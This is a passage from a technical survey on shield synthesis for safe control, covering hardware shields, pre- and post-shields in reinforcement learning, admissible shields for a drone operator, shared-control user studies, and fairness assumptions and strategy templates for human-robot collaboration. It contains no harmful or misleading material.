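| Design's outputs | 10 | 11 (error) | 11 (error) | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
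| 2-stabilizing shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Shield for repeated errors | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The 2-stabilizing shield changes every correct output from step 5 on. Wu and colleagues point out that in a bus arbiter, a shield in this fail-safe mode might refuse all requests. Their own shield has no such mode. After each error, its monitor recomputes which states a correct output could have led to, however soon the error follows the last one.

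A 1-stabilizing shield never enters the fail-safe mode, because it recovers before the next step. The 2015 paper also mentions a variant that restarts the counter after a second error, but fewer specifications have a k-stabilizing shield under that variant. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the 2015 method produced shields that could not handle repeated errors for 14 of 27 specifications. Their own method handled all 27, but sometimes the shields were much larger and took much longer to synthesize. For one specification, the shield grew from 753 to 27,338 states, and the synthesis time rose from 6 seconds to over 23 minutes.

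*DCSYNTH* (Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel, 2017) reports that the method of Wu and colleagues may also fail to find a shield even when the specification can be met. Its alternative treats the safety properties as a hard requirement and agreement with the design as a soft one, which the shield satisfies as far as possible at each step. Such a shield exists whenever the specification can be met, and for the specification with 27,338 states it needs only 14. But it looks only one step ahead, so agreeing with the design now may lead to more deviations later.

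### Before or after the decision

The hardware shield acts after the design has chosen an output. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) added another position when it applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There, a shield can act before the decision, by giving the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Later work calls these *pre-shields* and *post-shields*.

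For an ordinary safety condition, the pre-shield and post-shield use the same winning region. The pre-shield lists every action that keeps the system inside that region, which is the most permissive winning strategy that Bernet and colleagues described. In the workshop with a park move, the list at R2 would contain only "far". A post-shield would let "far" pass and change "near" to "far".

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. When a post-shield is converted into a pre-shield, the pre-shield's list contains every choice that the post-shield would leave unchanged. To convert a pre-shield into a post-shield, the designer also has to specify a replacement for each choice that is not on the list. The replacement could be a fixed action, such as braking, or the safe action that the learner rates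 highest.

A pre-shield requires a learner that can accept a restricted list of actions, while a post-shield can protect a finished controller whose workings nobody knows. If a post-shield is active during training, the designer must decide what reward to assign to a rejected action. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) lists two options: a penalty, or the reward that the replacement action earned. With the second option, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions because it never experiences their consequences, in which case it still needs the shield after training.

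*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares learners that had a pre-shield during training with learners that received a post-shield only after training, and reports that the pre-shielded learners performed better. Because the two groups differed in both the position of the shield and when it was added, the comparison does not show which difference led to the better performance.

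### Minimizing interference on average

A safety shield intervenes when an accident could otherwise follow. When the aim is good performance, such as short queues at a crossing, it is less clear when a shield should intervene. *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (Avni, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) proposed shields that weigh the benefit of each correction against its drawbacks.

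They use two long-run averages. The *behavioural score* (BEH) measures how badly the system performs, for instance by the length of the longest queue. The *interference score* (INT) is, in the simplest case, the share of time steps in which the shield changes the controller's command. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines them, and the best shield minimizes

sup over all controllers of the expected value of λ · INT + (1 − λ) · BEH

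Unlike a guideline's level of limitation, the interference score counts only the commands that the shield actually changes.

The shield is an optimal strategy in a game against the controller. In each round, the controller issues a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and chance determines the next state (for example, which cars arrive). This is a mean-payoff game with chance moves, and it has an optimal memoryless strategy. The shield is therefore a table with one entry for each combination of state and command, plus any memory the scores require.

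Designing a shield as if the controller were an opponent accounts for any bug the controller may have. Avni and colleagues admit that the assumption is crude, since the controller and the shield usually have similar aims. A shield designed this way may interfere more than necessary with a reasonable controller.

### Shields for learned traffic lights

Avni and colleagues trained a neural network to control traffic lights in a simulated city, usually one with two junctions. Each junction had a copy of the same shield, which received only a simplified count of the waiting cars. In most experiments, the shield was designed to balance the queues between the two directions. It took minutes to compute, had 2,592 table entries and occupied about 60 kilobytes, compared with about 3 megabytes for the network. The researchers measured success by the total waiting time of all cars.

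When training had included traffic like that, the shield intervened well below 10% of the time for most values of λ. From about λ = 0.5 upwards, the penalty for interfering was so high that the shield never intervened. When λ was very small, it intervened often and made traffic worse, because its simple rule could not match the trained network. At values in between, such as 0.4, the shield and network together did better than the network alone, which surprised the researchers.

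The shield was more useful in situations for which the network had not been trained:

- *Rush hour.* With much heavier traffic from north to south, a shield that gave this direction priority reduced waiting times for most values of λ below 0.7.
- *Different training data.* Six networks had been trained with between 65% and 90% of the traffic on the main road. Their waiting times differed much less with a shield than without one. Without it, the network trained at 90% did better than the one trained at 65% even when the actual share was 65%.
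- *A stuck light.* One badly trained network worked well for about half of the simulation, then left the main road on red permanently. With the shield, traffic kept flowing after only 20 changed commands in the whole run.
- *Buses.* A shield that penalized waiting buses gave them priority without retraining the network. Lower values of λ shortened their waiting time at the expense of other traffic.

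These results come from simulations with one fairly simple type of network. The shield is optimal only for the simplified model of the crossing, and Avni and colleagues prove no bound on waiting times in the detailed simulation or on a real road. λ also needs tuning, since a poor value can make the shield harmful or leave it idle. Könighofer's 2019 slides attach λ to the behavioural score instead, so a high value there makes the penalty for interference relatively small.

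### Shielding learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) later used shields in a more realistic setting, a driving simulator, to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections. These shields account for delays before information about an event reaches the car's computer. The thesis describes its experiments as the first to use shields for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

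Much current research concerns *probabilistic* shields, which accept a small risk because ruling out every conceivable accident could leave a car unable to move. Heck and colleagues prove that such shields, unlike classical ones, cannot both guarantee safety and never interfere with a controller that is already safe. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two situations, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the accident probability may be at most one half. A controller that chooses the fatal action in only one situation meets this limit, but one that chooses it in both always causes an accident. The shield observes only the situation that occurs, so it cannot tell the two controllers apart. It must either block some acceptable controllers or let an unacceptable one through.

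The probabilities may also be unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each one from samples and computes a shield for the worst values in those ranges. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence, and the shield restricts the learner less as the number of samples grows.

Few reinforcement-learning projects have used shields, mainly because the available software did not fit into the usual programming tools, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026). The paper provides a Python library that works with these tools and automatically generates the required models for a collection of small grid worlds. For any other application, someone still has to write a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety.

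## Shields that correct a human operator

A shield doesn't need to know what produces the commands, so it can also protect a machine from its operator's mistakes. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a surveillance drone mission in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), based on work they first presented in 2016. A k-stabilizing shield must hand control back within k steps of an error. They found that no such shield exists for this task, and developed a more flexible kind.

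### The drone and its six rules

A person at a ground station gives the drone high-level orders, such as "monitor this location". A planning program turns each order into waypoints and sends one per time step to the drone's autopilot. The person and the planner together take the place of the circuit in the hardware examples. The shield checks each waypoint and replaces any that would make a violation unavoidable.

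A waypoint may be bad because a tired or overloaded operator forgot a rule or did not know exactly how the planner would carry out an order. The planner may also have a bug, or a message may have been corrupted on its way to the drone.

The map has 15 waypoints, loc1 to loc15. It also shows a restricted zone where flying might be dangerous, the path of a possible adversary, and two ground sensors that report possible targets. The shield enforces six properties:

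1. The drone flies only between directly connected waypoints.
2. It does not stay at a waypoint with unreliable communication.
3. It leaves the restricted zone within two time steps.
4. It visits waypoints on the adversary's path at most once in any three time steps.
5. When a ground sensor reports a possible target, the drone visits a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
6. When the battery is low, the drone returns to the landing site at loc14 within ten steps.

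The last two properties require something to happen, but their deadlines turn them into safety conditions, because a missed deadline is a definite violation.

### A correction that never ends

Suppose the drone is at loc3 and the operator wants to monitor loc12, which lies in the restricted zone. This is the example that Humphrey and colleagues use to show why a k-stabilizing shield is impossible:

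| Step | Planner's command | Shield's command | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loc11 | loc11 | |
| 2 | loc12 | loc12 | |
| 3 | stay at loc12 | **loc15** | The drone has spent two steps in the restricted zone |
| 4 | loc13 | **loc14** | No direct connection from loc15 to loc13 |
| 5 | loc12 | **loc15** | No direct connection from loc14 to loc12 |
| 6 | loc13 | **loc14** | Same as step 4 |

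Only the command at step 3 is a mistake. From step 4 on, the planner commands flights between connected waypoints, but it plans them from an incorrect drone position.

The moves in this example show that loc12, loc13, loc14 and loc15 form a ring with no direct flight across it. After step 3, the drone is one connection away from the position the planner assumes. When the assumed position moves from loc12 to loc13, the drone moves from loc15 to loc14 on the other side of the ring, so the gap stays the same. The gap closes if the assumed position stays the same for a step, or if the planner happens to send the drone to the waypoint where it already is. If the operator keeps switching between loc12 and loc13, neither happens, so no limit k is large enough.

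The problem depends partly on how the model connects the components. A real autopilot reports the drone's position to the ground station, and a planner that used this report would plan its next flight from loc15. In the model, the operator and planner react only to the ground sensors and the battery signal, so the planner never takes the correction into account.

### Admissible shields

The operator in this example has no reason to keep the gap open. Humphrey and colleagues therefore define an *admissible* shield, which chooses its corrections after an error as follows:

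- If the shield can guarantee recovery within some number of steps, whatever commands follow, it achieves the smallest number it can guarantee.
- If it cannot guarantee recovery, it chooses a correction that allows the fastest recovery for at least some possible future commands.

For example, suppose the drone is at loc14 but the planner assumes it is at loc13. If the operator orders the drone to stay at loc13, an admissible shield sends it there, so its actual and assumed positions match again. A shield that sent it back to loc15 would not correct the error.

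The term *admissible* comes from game theory. One strategy *dominates* another if it never takes longer to recover, from any state and whatever the other player does, and is faster in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

An admissible shield, like a guideline, relies on the operator's good will, but only to recover quickly. The six properties hold even if the operator does everything possible to prolong the deviation. An admissible shield also handles further errors during recovery, so it does not need the fail-safe mode of the 2015 shields.

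### The five synthesis steps

The construction follows the one for k-stabilizing shields, with a different counter and a different final game:

1. *Build the violation monitor.* It tracks the possible states after an error as before, but in place of a countdown from k it has a variable d with three values. An error sets d to 2, and the shield may deviate as long as d is above 0. An extra output lets the shield end the recovery, which lowers d to 1 and then, unless another error occurs, to 0.
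2. *Build the deviation monitor.* This is unchanged.
3. *Solve a safety game.* The rules are the same, with d as the counter. Instead of a single winning strategy, the program keeps the most permissive one, with all its choices.
4. *Build a Büchi game.* This is a game that a player wins by making the play return to certain states again and again. The shield may use only the choices from step 3, and it must bring d down to 0 or 1 again and again. A shield that stayed in recovery forever would lose.
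5. *Find an admissible strategy.* Where the shield can force a recovery, the program fixes a winning strategy that does so as fast as possible. Everywhere else, it pretends that one player chooses all the moves, including the operator's, and looks for the shortest route to recovery. The shield then plays its own part of that route.

The program no longer has to try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which would never end for the drone. But it still has to track sets of states, so its running time grows exponentially. Humphrey and colleagues give a bound proportional to 2ʳ for an automaton with r states, but the numbers of states and moves in their proof support only a weaker bound, proportional to r³ · 2³ʳ.

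They computed shields for the map with 15 waypoints, a part of it with 8, and a doubled version with 31. A selection:

| Waypoints | Properties enforced | Automaton states | Steps to recovery, with the operator's help | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| 8 | 1, 5 (second sensor) | 32 | 3 | 7 s |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 12 s |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23 | 5 | 28 s |
| 15 | 1, 2, 3, 5 (first sensor) | 100 | 6 | 307 s |
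| 15 | 1, 6 | 115 | 7 | 690 s |
| 31 | 1 | 32 | 6 | 122 s |
| 31 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 38 | 6 | 238 s |

The recovery times assume that the operator helps, so recovery can take longer if the operator does not. Properties with long deadlines require the most computation, because the automaton has to count the steps. Computation time also grows with the size of the map. For two automata with 32 states each, the shield for 31 waypoints took 17 times as long to compute as the one for 8. None of the reported runs enforces all six properties together.

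### Listing the safe commands and explaining the rest

The planner's position differs from the real one because the shield changes a command after the operator has given it. In the longer 2017 journal version of their shield paper, whose co-authors include Humphrey and Topcu, Bloem and colleagues put the shield before the operator instead. Like the pre-shield for a learning program, this shield offers a list of safe waypoints to choose from. It never changes a command, so it has no deviation to recover from.

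Such a shield is also much easier to compute, because it needs only the winning region. For properties 1 and 6 on the map with 15 waypoints, the program took 1.6 seconds instead of 690, though it ran on a faster computer. The 1.6 seconds include preparing explanations for the operator.

Explanations matter because an operator who finds a waypoint missing from the list may not see why. The program builds an explanation in stages:

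1. It finds an *unsafe core*, a smallest set of properties that is enough by itself to make the command unsafe. It can also leave out signals that play no part.
2. It computes a *counterstrategy*, which shows how future events could lead to a violation after that command, whatever the operator did next.
3. It looks for a *countertrace*, a single sequence of events that would do the same. This is easier to understand, but it does not always exist and can be expensive to find, so the program uses a shortcut that may fail.
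4. It shows the operator a graph of the ways in which the mission could then unfold.

In the paper's example, the drone is at loc11 and has already spent two steps in the restricted zone. It could reach loc3, loc10 and loc12 or stay where it is. The shield removes loc11 and loc12 from the list because of property 3, and all distant waypoints because of property 1. The operator can choose between loc3 and loc10, and a panel on the screen shows the reasons.

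Here one property is enough to explain each missing waypoint, but other cases need two. For example, if the battery is low and a waypoint is too far from the landing site, the unsafe core consists of properties 1 and 6. Property 6 alone does not rule out the waypoint, because without property 1 the drone could jump straight to loc14.

Bloem and colleagues built the shield into a flight simulator and measured computing times. They did not test it with human operators, so their work does not show whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them.

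*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the operator explanations at three levels of detail. In its example, an operator asks why a vehicle at position 3 may not keep its speed when there is an object at position 7. A small decision tree first explains the risk of the situation, and a second one explains which actions the shield allows in similar situations. If the operator wants to know more, a diagram shows what could happen after the forbidden action even if the vehicle took only the safest available actions from then on.

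### What overriding changes in the workshop

Suppose the worker in the ten-state workshop controls a second arm from another room. Every operator input is now a command that a filter can change before it takes effect. The filter has to do the following:

| State | Commands that pass | Commands to replace | Possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | narrow, open | block | narrow or open |
| H1 | work | reach, lean, push | work |
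| H2near | work | reach | work |
| H2far | work, rest | none | |

The commands to replace are exactly the hard advice of the nominal guideline, apart from its idle entry for H3. This follows from adding a new state after each operator command, in which the filter selects the input to carry out from all those that were available to the operator. An operator state is then lost only if *all* its inputs lead to lost states, which is the rule that defines the losing set. The attractor shrinks from ten states to the three in the losing set, and the winning region grows from no states to seven.

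In supervisory control terms, the worker's inputs have become controllable events, so a supervisor can solve a problem it could not solve before. The result also agrees with a general principle in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), which states that for shields computed from games, a most permissive winning strategy, if one exists, gives the shield that interferes least.

The match does not extend to soft advice, because a filter affects the worker only when it changes a command. If the arm always uses the far end and the filter replaces block with open, the worker can cause at most one override per round, either by commanding block at H0 or by choosing narrow and then reaching at H1. This is 0.5 overrides per operator turn. Prohibiting the narrow layout halves the level of limitation from 2 to 1, but having the filter override that layout as well does not lower the worst-case number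 of overrides, because the worker can still command block in every round.

The choice of replacement affects the worst case. If the filter replaced block with narrow, the worker could command block at H0 and reach at H1 in the same round, which would double the worst case to one override per turn.

### When only some actions can be overridden

A filter can correct an operator's action only if a machine carries it out. It can overwrite a waypoint, for example, but not a hand movement. In many workplaces, people perform some actions through a machine and others directly. Suppose a worker sets the layout of a powered bench by pressing a button but handles the parts by hand. A filter can then change the choice at H0, but not what happens at H1, H2near or H2far.

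If the filter always changes narrow and block to open, and the arm always goes to the far end, no accident is possible, whatever the worker does with their hands. The play only passes through R0, H0, R2 and H2far, and no input at H2far is dangerous. This guarantee doesn't depend on compliance, but the filter must override narrow, which was previously only a matter of soft advice. If the filter instead lets narrow pass and the system advises the worker at H1, the worker keeps a useful layout, but safety again depends on whether they follow the advice.

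The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Guideline | Shield that overwrites commands | Shield that lists safe commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | The operator, who receives advice | The operator, whose commands may change | The operator, who has fewer commands to choose from |
| Who has the final say | The operator | The shield | The operator, within the list |
| When it is possible | The operator can receive the advice in time | Every dangerous action passes through the machine | Every dangerous action passes through the machine, and there is time to choose from a list |
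| What is kept low | The average number of forbidden inputs per turn | Changes to commands and the time until recovery | The number of commands missing from the list |
| What happens on disobedience | Soft advice: a new guideline. Hard advice: the system stops | The unsafe command has no effect | The operator cannot select an unsafe command |

A car's computer can take over the brakes and steering from the driver, but it cannot control a pedestrian. Systems can also combine shields with guidelines. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) computes a controller for a car from a game in which the driver's actions are uncontrollable. In the controller's normal mode, the driver has full authority, and the system can also send a message prompting the driver to reassess the situation.

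### How people react to a filter

User studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested filters that change a person's commands for continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle. Like shields, these filters keep the machine inside a set of states from which it can stay safe. This set corresponds to the winning region.

In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025), 66 people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They had to reach a series of goals without touching the obstacles. Every participant did the task with and without a filter, practicing for two minutes before each condition, and half used the filter first. At every step, the filter considered the accelerations that would keep the robot in the safe set and chose the one closest to the participant's.

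No collisions occurred while the filter was on. Participants also finished faster, even after the researchers subtracted collision delays from the unassisted times. They reported less effort and frustration and felt safer. One participant described taking shorter and more aggressive routes with the filter on, which may partly explain the faster times.

Participants also agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions" when the filter was on, even though only the filter ever changed their commands. They may have judged whether the robot did what they intended, which did not include hitting walls.

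Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared two kinds of filter in a realistic car-racing simulator. Both used the same neural network, which estimates a safety margin h for the car. Once h falls below zero, the car can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision or staying on the track. The *last-resort* filter leaves the driver alone until h reaches zero, then takes over completely. The *smooth* filter also limits how quickly the margin may shrink:

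h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. The filter picks the steering and pedal input that satisfies this condition and is closest to the driver's own. With a small α it steps in early, while the margin is still large.

The 83 participants drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), and then for another five minutes without help. They all knew they might receive assistance in the second session, but not which kind.

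| During the second session | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with interventions | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, but drivers felt significantly more in control with it. They did not feel significantly less in control than drivers without a filter. They also found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than drivers with the last-resort filter. The smooth filter reduced failures to almost zero, significantly fewer than without a filter, but its advantage over the last-resort filter was not significant. For collisions alone, no difference was significant.

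These results challenge the idea of minimum deviation, which comes from hardware shields and requires that a shield never act before a violation has become unavoidable. A sudden correction is no problem for a circuit, but a driver may prefer several small ones. However, the last-resort filter acts later than the other filter and also ignores what the driver is trying to do. The filter in the maze study acted late too, but it stayed as close as possible to the participant's command, and people still felt in control. This suggests that ignoring the driver's input does more harm than acting late, although the two tasks are too different to be sure.

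The racing study also shows a limit of worst-case reasoning. Oh and colleagues did not train the filter against a hostile opponent, because one can always cause a collision by swerving sideways. A filter that guarded against this would have made overtaking impossible.

Two smaller studies found less clear benefits. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), ten people used virtual reality to guide a robot arm that had to put three cubes in a basket without hitting obstacles. They tried each of six combinations of collision avoidance and automatic assistance five times. Some preferred no help, while others preferred automatic assistance with a strict safety filter. The differences in their ratings were not statistically significant.

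In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), people steered a legged robot around obstacles. Shared control reduced their effort by about 51%, and nine out of ten participants preferred it for long periods of work, but it did not make the robot significantly safer. The system gave the person more influence whenever they touched the joystick, so it was closer to an assistant than to a shield.

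People may also come to rely on a filter. In the maze study, participants who started with the filter were slower when they later had to steer without it, while starting without the filter did not affect later performance with it. Oh and colleagues warn that long use could keep drivers from improving their own skills. Drivers can also turn a filter off, and it then no longer protects them. Oh and colleagues note that some switch off their car's lane-keeping system because it makes the car bounce between the lane markings, even though it works.

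None of these studies compares overriding with advice alone. Oh and colleagues suggest combining the two, with cues that coach the driver before the filter has to override them. In the remote-controlled workshop, such a system would advise the worker against the narrow layout, but override only dangerous movements near the gripper and the command to block the arm's path.

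## Advice for tasks that must keep making progress

A guideline can keep a shared task safe without any work getting done. Suppose the arm in the ten-state workshop must also assemble large parts, which need the whole bench, so it has to reach R2 again and again. A worker who follows the nominal guideline may still leave a narrow gap in every round. The play then stays safe but circles through R0, H0, R1 and H1 forever, and the arm never assembles a large part.

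This play violates a *liveness condition*, a requirement that something wanted happens eventually, or again and again. Narrow layouts do damage only when they are repeated endlessly, so no single input causes the violation. Advice for such tasks must therefore include what the operator should do from time to time, as well as what to avoid.

### Blocked without an accident

Two agents can block each other even if they want the same thing. In the block-placing task of Gitelson and colleagues, where the person and the robot can also remove blocks, both may want to fill a diagonal of the grid. If the person insists on one diagonal and the robot on the other, they may keep moving forever without either finishing. This is called a *live-lock*. A safety shield does not help, because none of the moves is unsafe.

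We also can't observe the moment a liveness condition fails because, as Bloem and colleagues point out, if an event hasn't happened yet, we may not have waited long enough. The drone mission avoided this problem by using deadlines, which turn a liveness condition into a safety condition. In the workshop, a deadline of ten rounds would make the tenth narrow layout in a row a definite violation. But the model would then have to count rounds, and the designer would have to justify choosing ten.

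A guideline could secure the large parts by forbidding the narrow layout. This is stricter than necessary, because one open bench in every hundred rounds would satisfy the task as stated. But a guideline's advice depends only on the current state, so it cannot require an open bench only some of the time.

### Parity conditions

Engineers often write such tasks in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The formula □◇R2 means that at every moment a visit to R2 still lies ahead, so the play visits R2 infinitely often. This is a Büchi condition, like the one used to construct admissible shields. A *co-Büchi condition* requires that unwanted states eventually stop occurring. For example, a workshop may tolerate narrow layouts while the worker clears a backlog, but not forever.

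A *parity condition* can combine both kinds of requirement. The designer gives every state a whole number, and the condition holds if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Here are three possible numberings for the workshop, without X because the hard advice already keeps the play away from it:

| Task | R1 (narrow gap) | R2 (open bench) | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bench again and again | 1 | 2 | 1 |
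| Stop leaving narrow gaps eventually | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, endless visits to R1 would make 3 the highest recurring number, and the task would fail no matter how often the bench was open. If the narrow layouts stop, the worker must still keep opening the bench, because otherwise only 1 would recur. Some papers use the lowest recurring number instead of the highest, which makes no real difference.

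Every LTL task can be translated into a parity condition on a suitable graph. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the translation involves two steps that can each make the model exponentially larger, and that this growth is unavoidable in general.

### Fairness assumptions

Chatterjee and colleagues handle the two parts of a task separately. They first compute the safety assumption, which lists moves the environment must never make. They then add a *strongly fair assumption*, which lists other environment moves. If the play visits a state infinitely often, the environment must take every move listed for that state infinitely often.

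For the large parts, the list needs only one move, "open" at H0. A worker who opens the bench in one round out of a thousand satisfies the assumption, as long as they keep doing so forever.

The condition "if the play visits a state infinitely often" stops a controller from counting as correct just by blocking the worker. Without it, the assumption would require the worker to open the bench infinitely often. An arm that can park could then do so forever and keep the worker from ever reaching H0. That would break the assumption, and a controller that only had to work under the assumption would count as correct. A worker who never reaches H0 still satisfies the fair assumption, so a controller that parks forever fails.

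Bloem and colleagues describe a similar loophole. An environment must send requests infinitely often, but may not repeat a request before the system has granted it. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot do both. One common synthesis method closes such loopholes by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This method does not help if the system only has to grant requests eventually, because there is no definite moment at which refusing to grant them breaks that requirement.

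Writing a good assumption by hand is difficult. In a hardware specification by Chatterjee and colleagues, the system must eventually grant every request, but may not grant anything in the step after a grant or a "cancel" signal. An environment that always cancels makes this impossible. They consider several remedies, including these:

| Assumption about the environment | Assessment |
|---|---|
| It never cancels | Sufficient, but the system could then ignore the cancel signal |
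| It refrains from cancelling infinitely often | Restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| After each request, it refrains from cancelling at least once, possibly in the step of the request itself | Too weak |
| The same, but counting only from the next step | Sufficient |

The third assumption fails because the environment may pause its cancelling only while the system is granting an earlier request. The system cannot grant twice in a row, so it misses its only chance. The fourth is still not the weakest assumption, since the environment does not need to stop cancelling after the system has answered the request.

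Some tasks have no single weakest assumption. Suppose a system must either hold its output high until signal 1 arrives or hold it low until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 will arrive is enough, and so is assuming that signal 2 will arrive. But assuming only that one of them will arrive is not enough, because the system has to choose an output before it is clear which one is coming.

### Why the shortest list is hard to find

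The shortest list of fair moves would give the operator the least to do, at least as measured by the number of moves. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding this list is NP-hard, even for Büchi conditions, by showing that a fast method would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula satisfies all its clauses, each of which has a form such as "a or b or not c".

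Their proof turns a formula with n variables into a game:

1. Each variable has two operator states, one for "true" and one for "false". From each of them, the operator can move to the goal or avoid it.
2. Each variable also has a controller state where the controller picks one of these two operator states.
3. Each clause has a controller state where the controller picks one of the three operator states that would satisfy the clause.
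4. The operator decides which of the controller states the play reaches.

A list of n fair moves is enough exactly when the formula has a solution. The operator can send the play to any variable, so each variable needs a fair move to the goal from its "true" or its "false" state. With only n fair moves, each variable gets exactly one, which sets it to true or false. The operator can also send the play to any clause, so at least one of these choices must satisfy each clause. The operator chooses the controller state by moving through a large grid, so fair moves used on this choice are wasted.

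A program can quickly find a list from which no move can be dropped, although a shorter list may exist. It starts by requiring all operator moves to be fair. If that is not enough, no list works. Otherwise, it removes one move at a time as long as the remaining moves are enough. In the workshop, after the program excludes the unsafe moves, only "open" at H0 remains.

Each removal requires testing whether the shorter list is still sufficient. To do this, Chatterjee and colleagues replace the fair choices with random ones. At H0, a coin toss would decide whether the bench is open or the worker may choose freely. If the play returns to H0 infinitely often, the toss comes up "open" infinitely often with probability one. The controller can win this game with probability one exactly when it can win under the fairness assumption.

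The test takes quadratic time for Büchi and co-Büchi conditions. In 2008, no polynomial-time test was known for parity conditions in general. The 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games provides one, because the test reduces to a parity game and parity games translate into mean-payoff games.

### Strategy templates

Fairness assumptions can require the worker to do something again and again, but not to stop doing something. In the original workshop, for example, no list of fair moves can guarantee that narrow layouts eventually end, because a worker who never stops alternating between narrow and open layouts satisfies any such list.

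These assumptions can also exclude harmless behaviour. Suppose the worker could make room for large parts by either opening the bench or rolling it aside. If the assumption lists only opening, a worker who always rolls the bench aside breaks it, even though the arm gets all the room it needs. If it lists both actions, the worker must keep doing both.

*Strategy templates*, which Anand, Nayak and Schmuck introduced in 2023, avoid both problems. A template describes infinitely many strategies at once by local rules about a player's moves. It contains three types of rule:

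| Rule | Meaning | Example in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe move | Never take it | Block at H0 |
| Co-live move | Take it only finitely often | Narrow at H0, if narrow layouts must eventually stop |
| Live group | If the play keeps returning to states where the group has moves, take at least one move from the group infinitely often | Open the bench or roll it aside |

A template does not prescribe the order or timing of the moves. The worker may leave a narrow gap a hundred times, open the bench once, and go back to narrow gaps, as long as the bench is eventually open again.

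*Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) matches unsafe moves to safety conditions, live groups to Büchi conditions and co-live moves to co-Büchi conditions. For parity conditions, the assumptions also use conditional live groups, which apply only if the play keeps returning to certain other states.

For shared tasks, a program computes one template for the robot and one for the person. The person's template allows every play that completes the robot's task, so it excludes no useful form of cooperation. If the person follows it, every robot strategy that follows the robot's template completes the task.

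### A robot that adapts before it asks

Gitelson and colleagues use this pair of templates to let a robot work with a person whose aims it does not know. In their main example, the robot must repeatedly produce a grid with blocks in at least four of its nine cells and no two blocks side by side. The person wants to fill a diagonal. Both succeed if there are blocks in all four corners and the centre. But if the robot keeps working towards blocks in the middle of each side, the centre must stay empty, so the person cannot fill a diagonal.

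The robot therefore picks at random, at each turn, from the moves that its template allows, rather than committing to one plan. If the person obstructs one attempt, the play eventually returns to the same situation, and the robot may try something else. It keeps trying until an attempt fits, without learning what the person wants. Gitelson and colleagues call this adapting to the person's behaviour.

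Random choices are not enough if the person keeps obstructing every attempt. The robot then asks for a cooperative move, such as taking a block out of the centre, while the lapse rate is above the threshold α, a number between 0 and 1. The person lapses by taking a co-live move or passing up a live group.

With α = 0, a single lapse is enough to trigger a request. With α = 1, the robot never asks, since the frequency cannot exceed 1. The designer can therefore use α to set how frequent lapses must be before the robot asks.

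A lapse in this count does not necessarily violate the template. A worker who opens the bench every second round complies fully with the live group, even though they skip it half the time. This worker would receive requests at every threshold Gitelson and colleagues tested, up to 0.10. The count reveals a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, but keeping it low takes more cooperation than the task strictly needs.

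### What follows if the person eventually listens

The robot completes its task if the person follows their template from some point on and has made no unsafe move before then. Other earlier lapses don't prevent this, because live groups and co-live moves only concern what happens infinitely often. Since the robot chooses at random, the guarantee holds with probability one. There is no deadline, so the task may take a long time.

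Complying with the template differs slightly from obeying the requests. Suppose narrow layouts must eventually stop, but the worker leaves a narrow gap in one round out of twenty forever. The lapse frequency is at most 5%, so with α = 0.07 the robot eventually stops making requests. The task fails even though the worker might have gladly obeyed a request. This happens because a co-live move must stop completely, while a threshold above zero allows a small share of lapses indefinitely. A designer can avoid the problem by having the robot always warn about co-live moves after some number of lapses, whatever their frequency.

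### The robot arm and the simulated kitchen

The block-placing trial showed that Gitelson and colleagues' method works on a physical robot arm, but it did not measure how often the arm succeeded or what people thought of the requests.

The researchers collected more data in Overcooked-AI, where the simulated human chose its actions partly at random. Neither player knew the other's recipe. Each run ended when the two had delivered ten soups or reached 500 moves, and the researchers repeated each setting ten times.

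| Robot's recipe | Human's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 onions | 3 onions | Both always succeeded, and the robot made no requests |
| 3 onions | 2 onions | No soup could suit both; at α = 0.07, each recipe made up about half of the soups |
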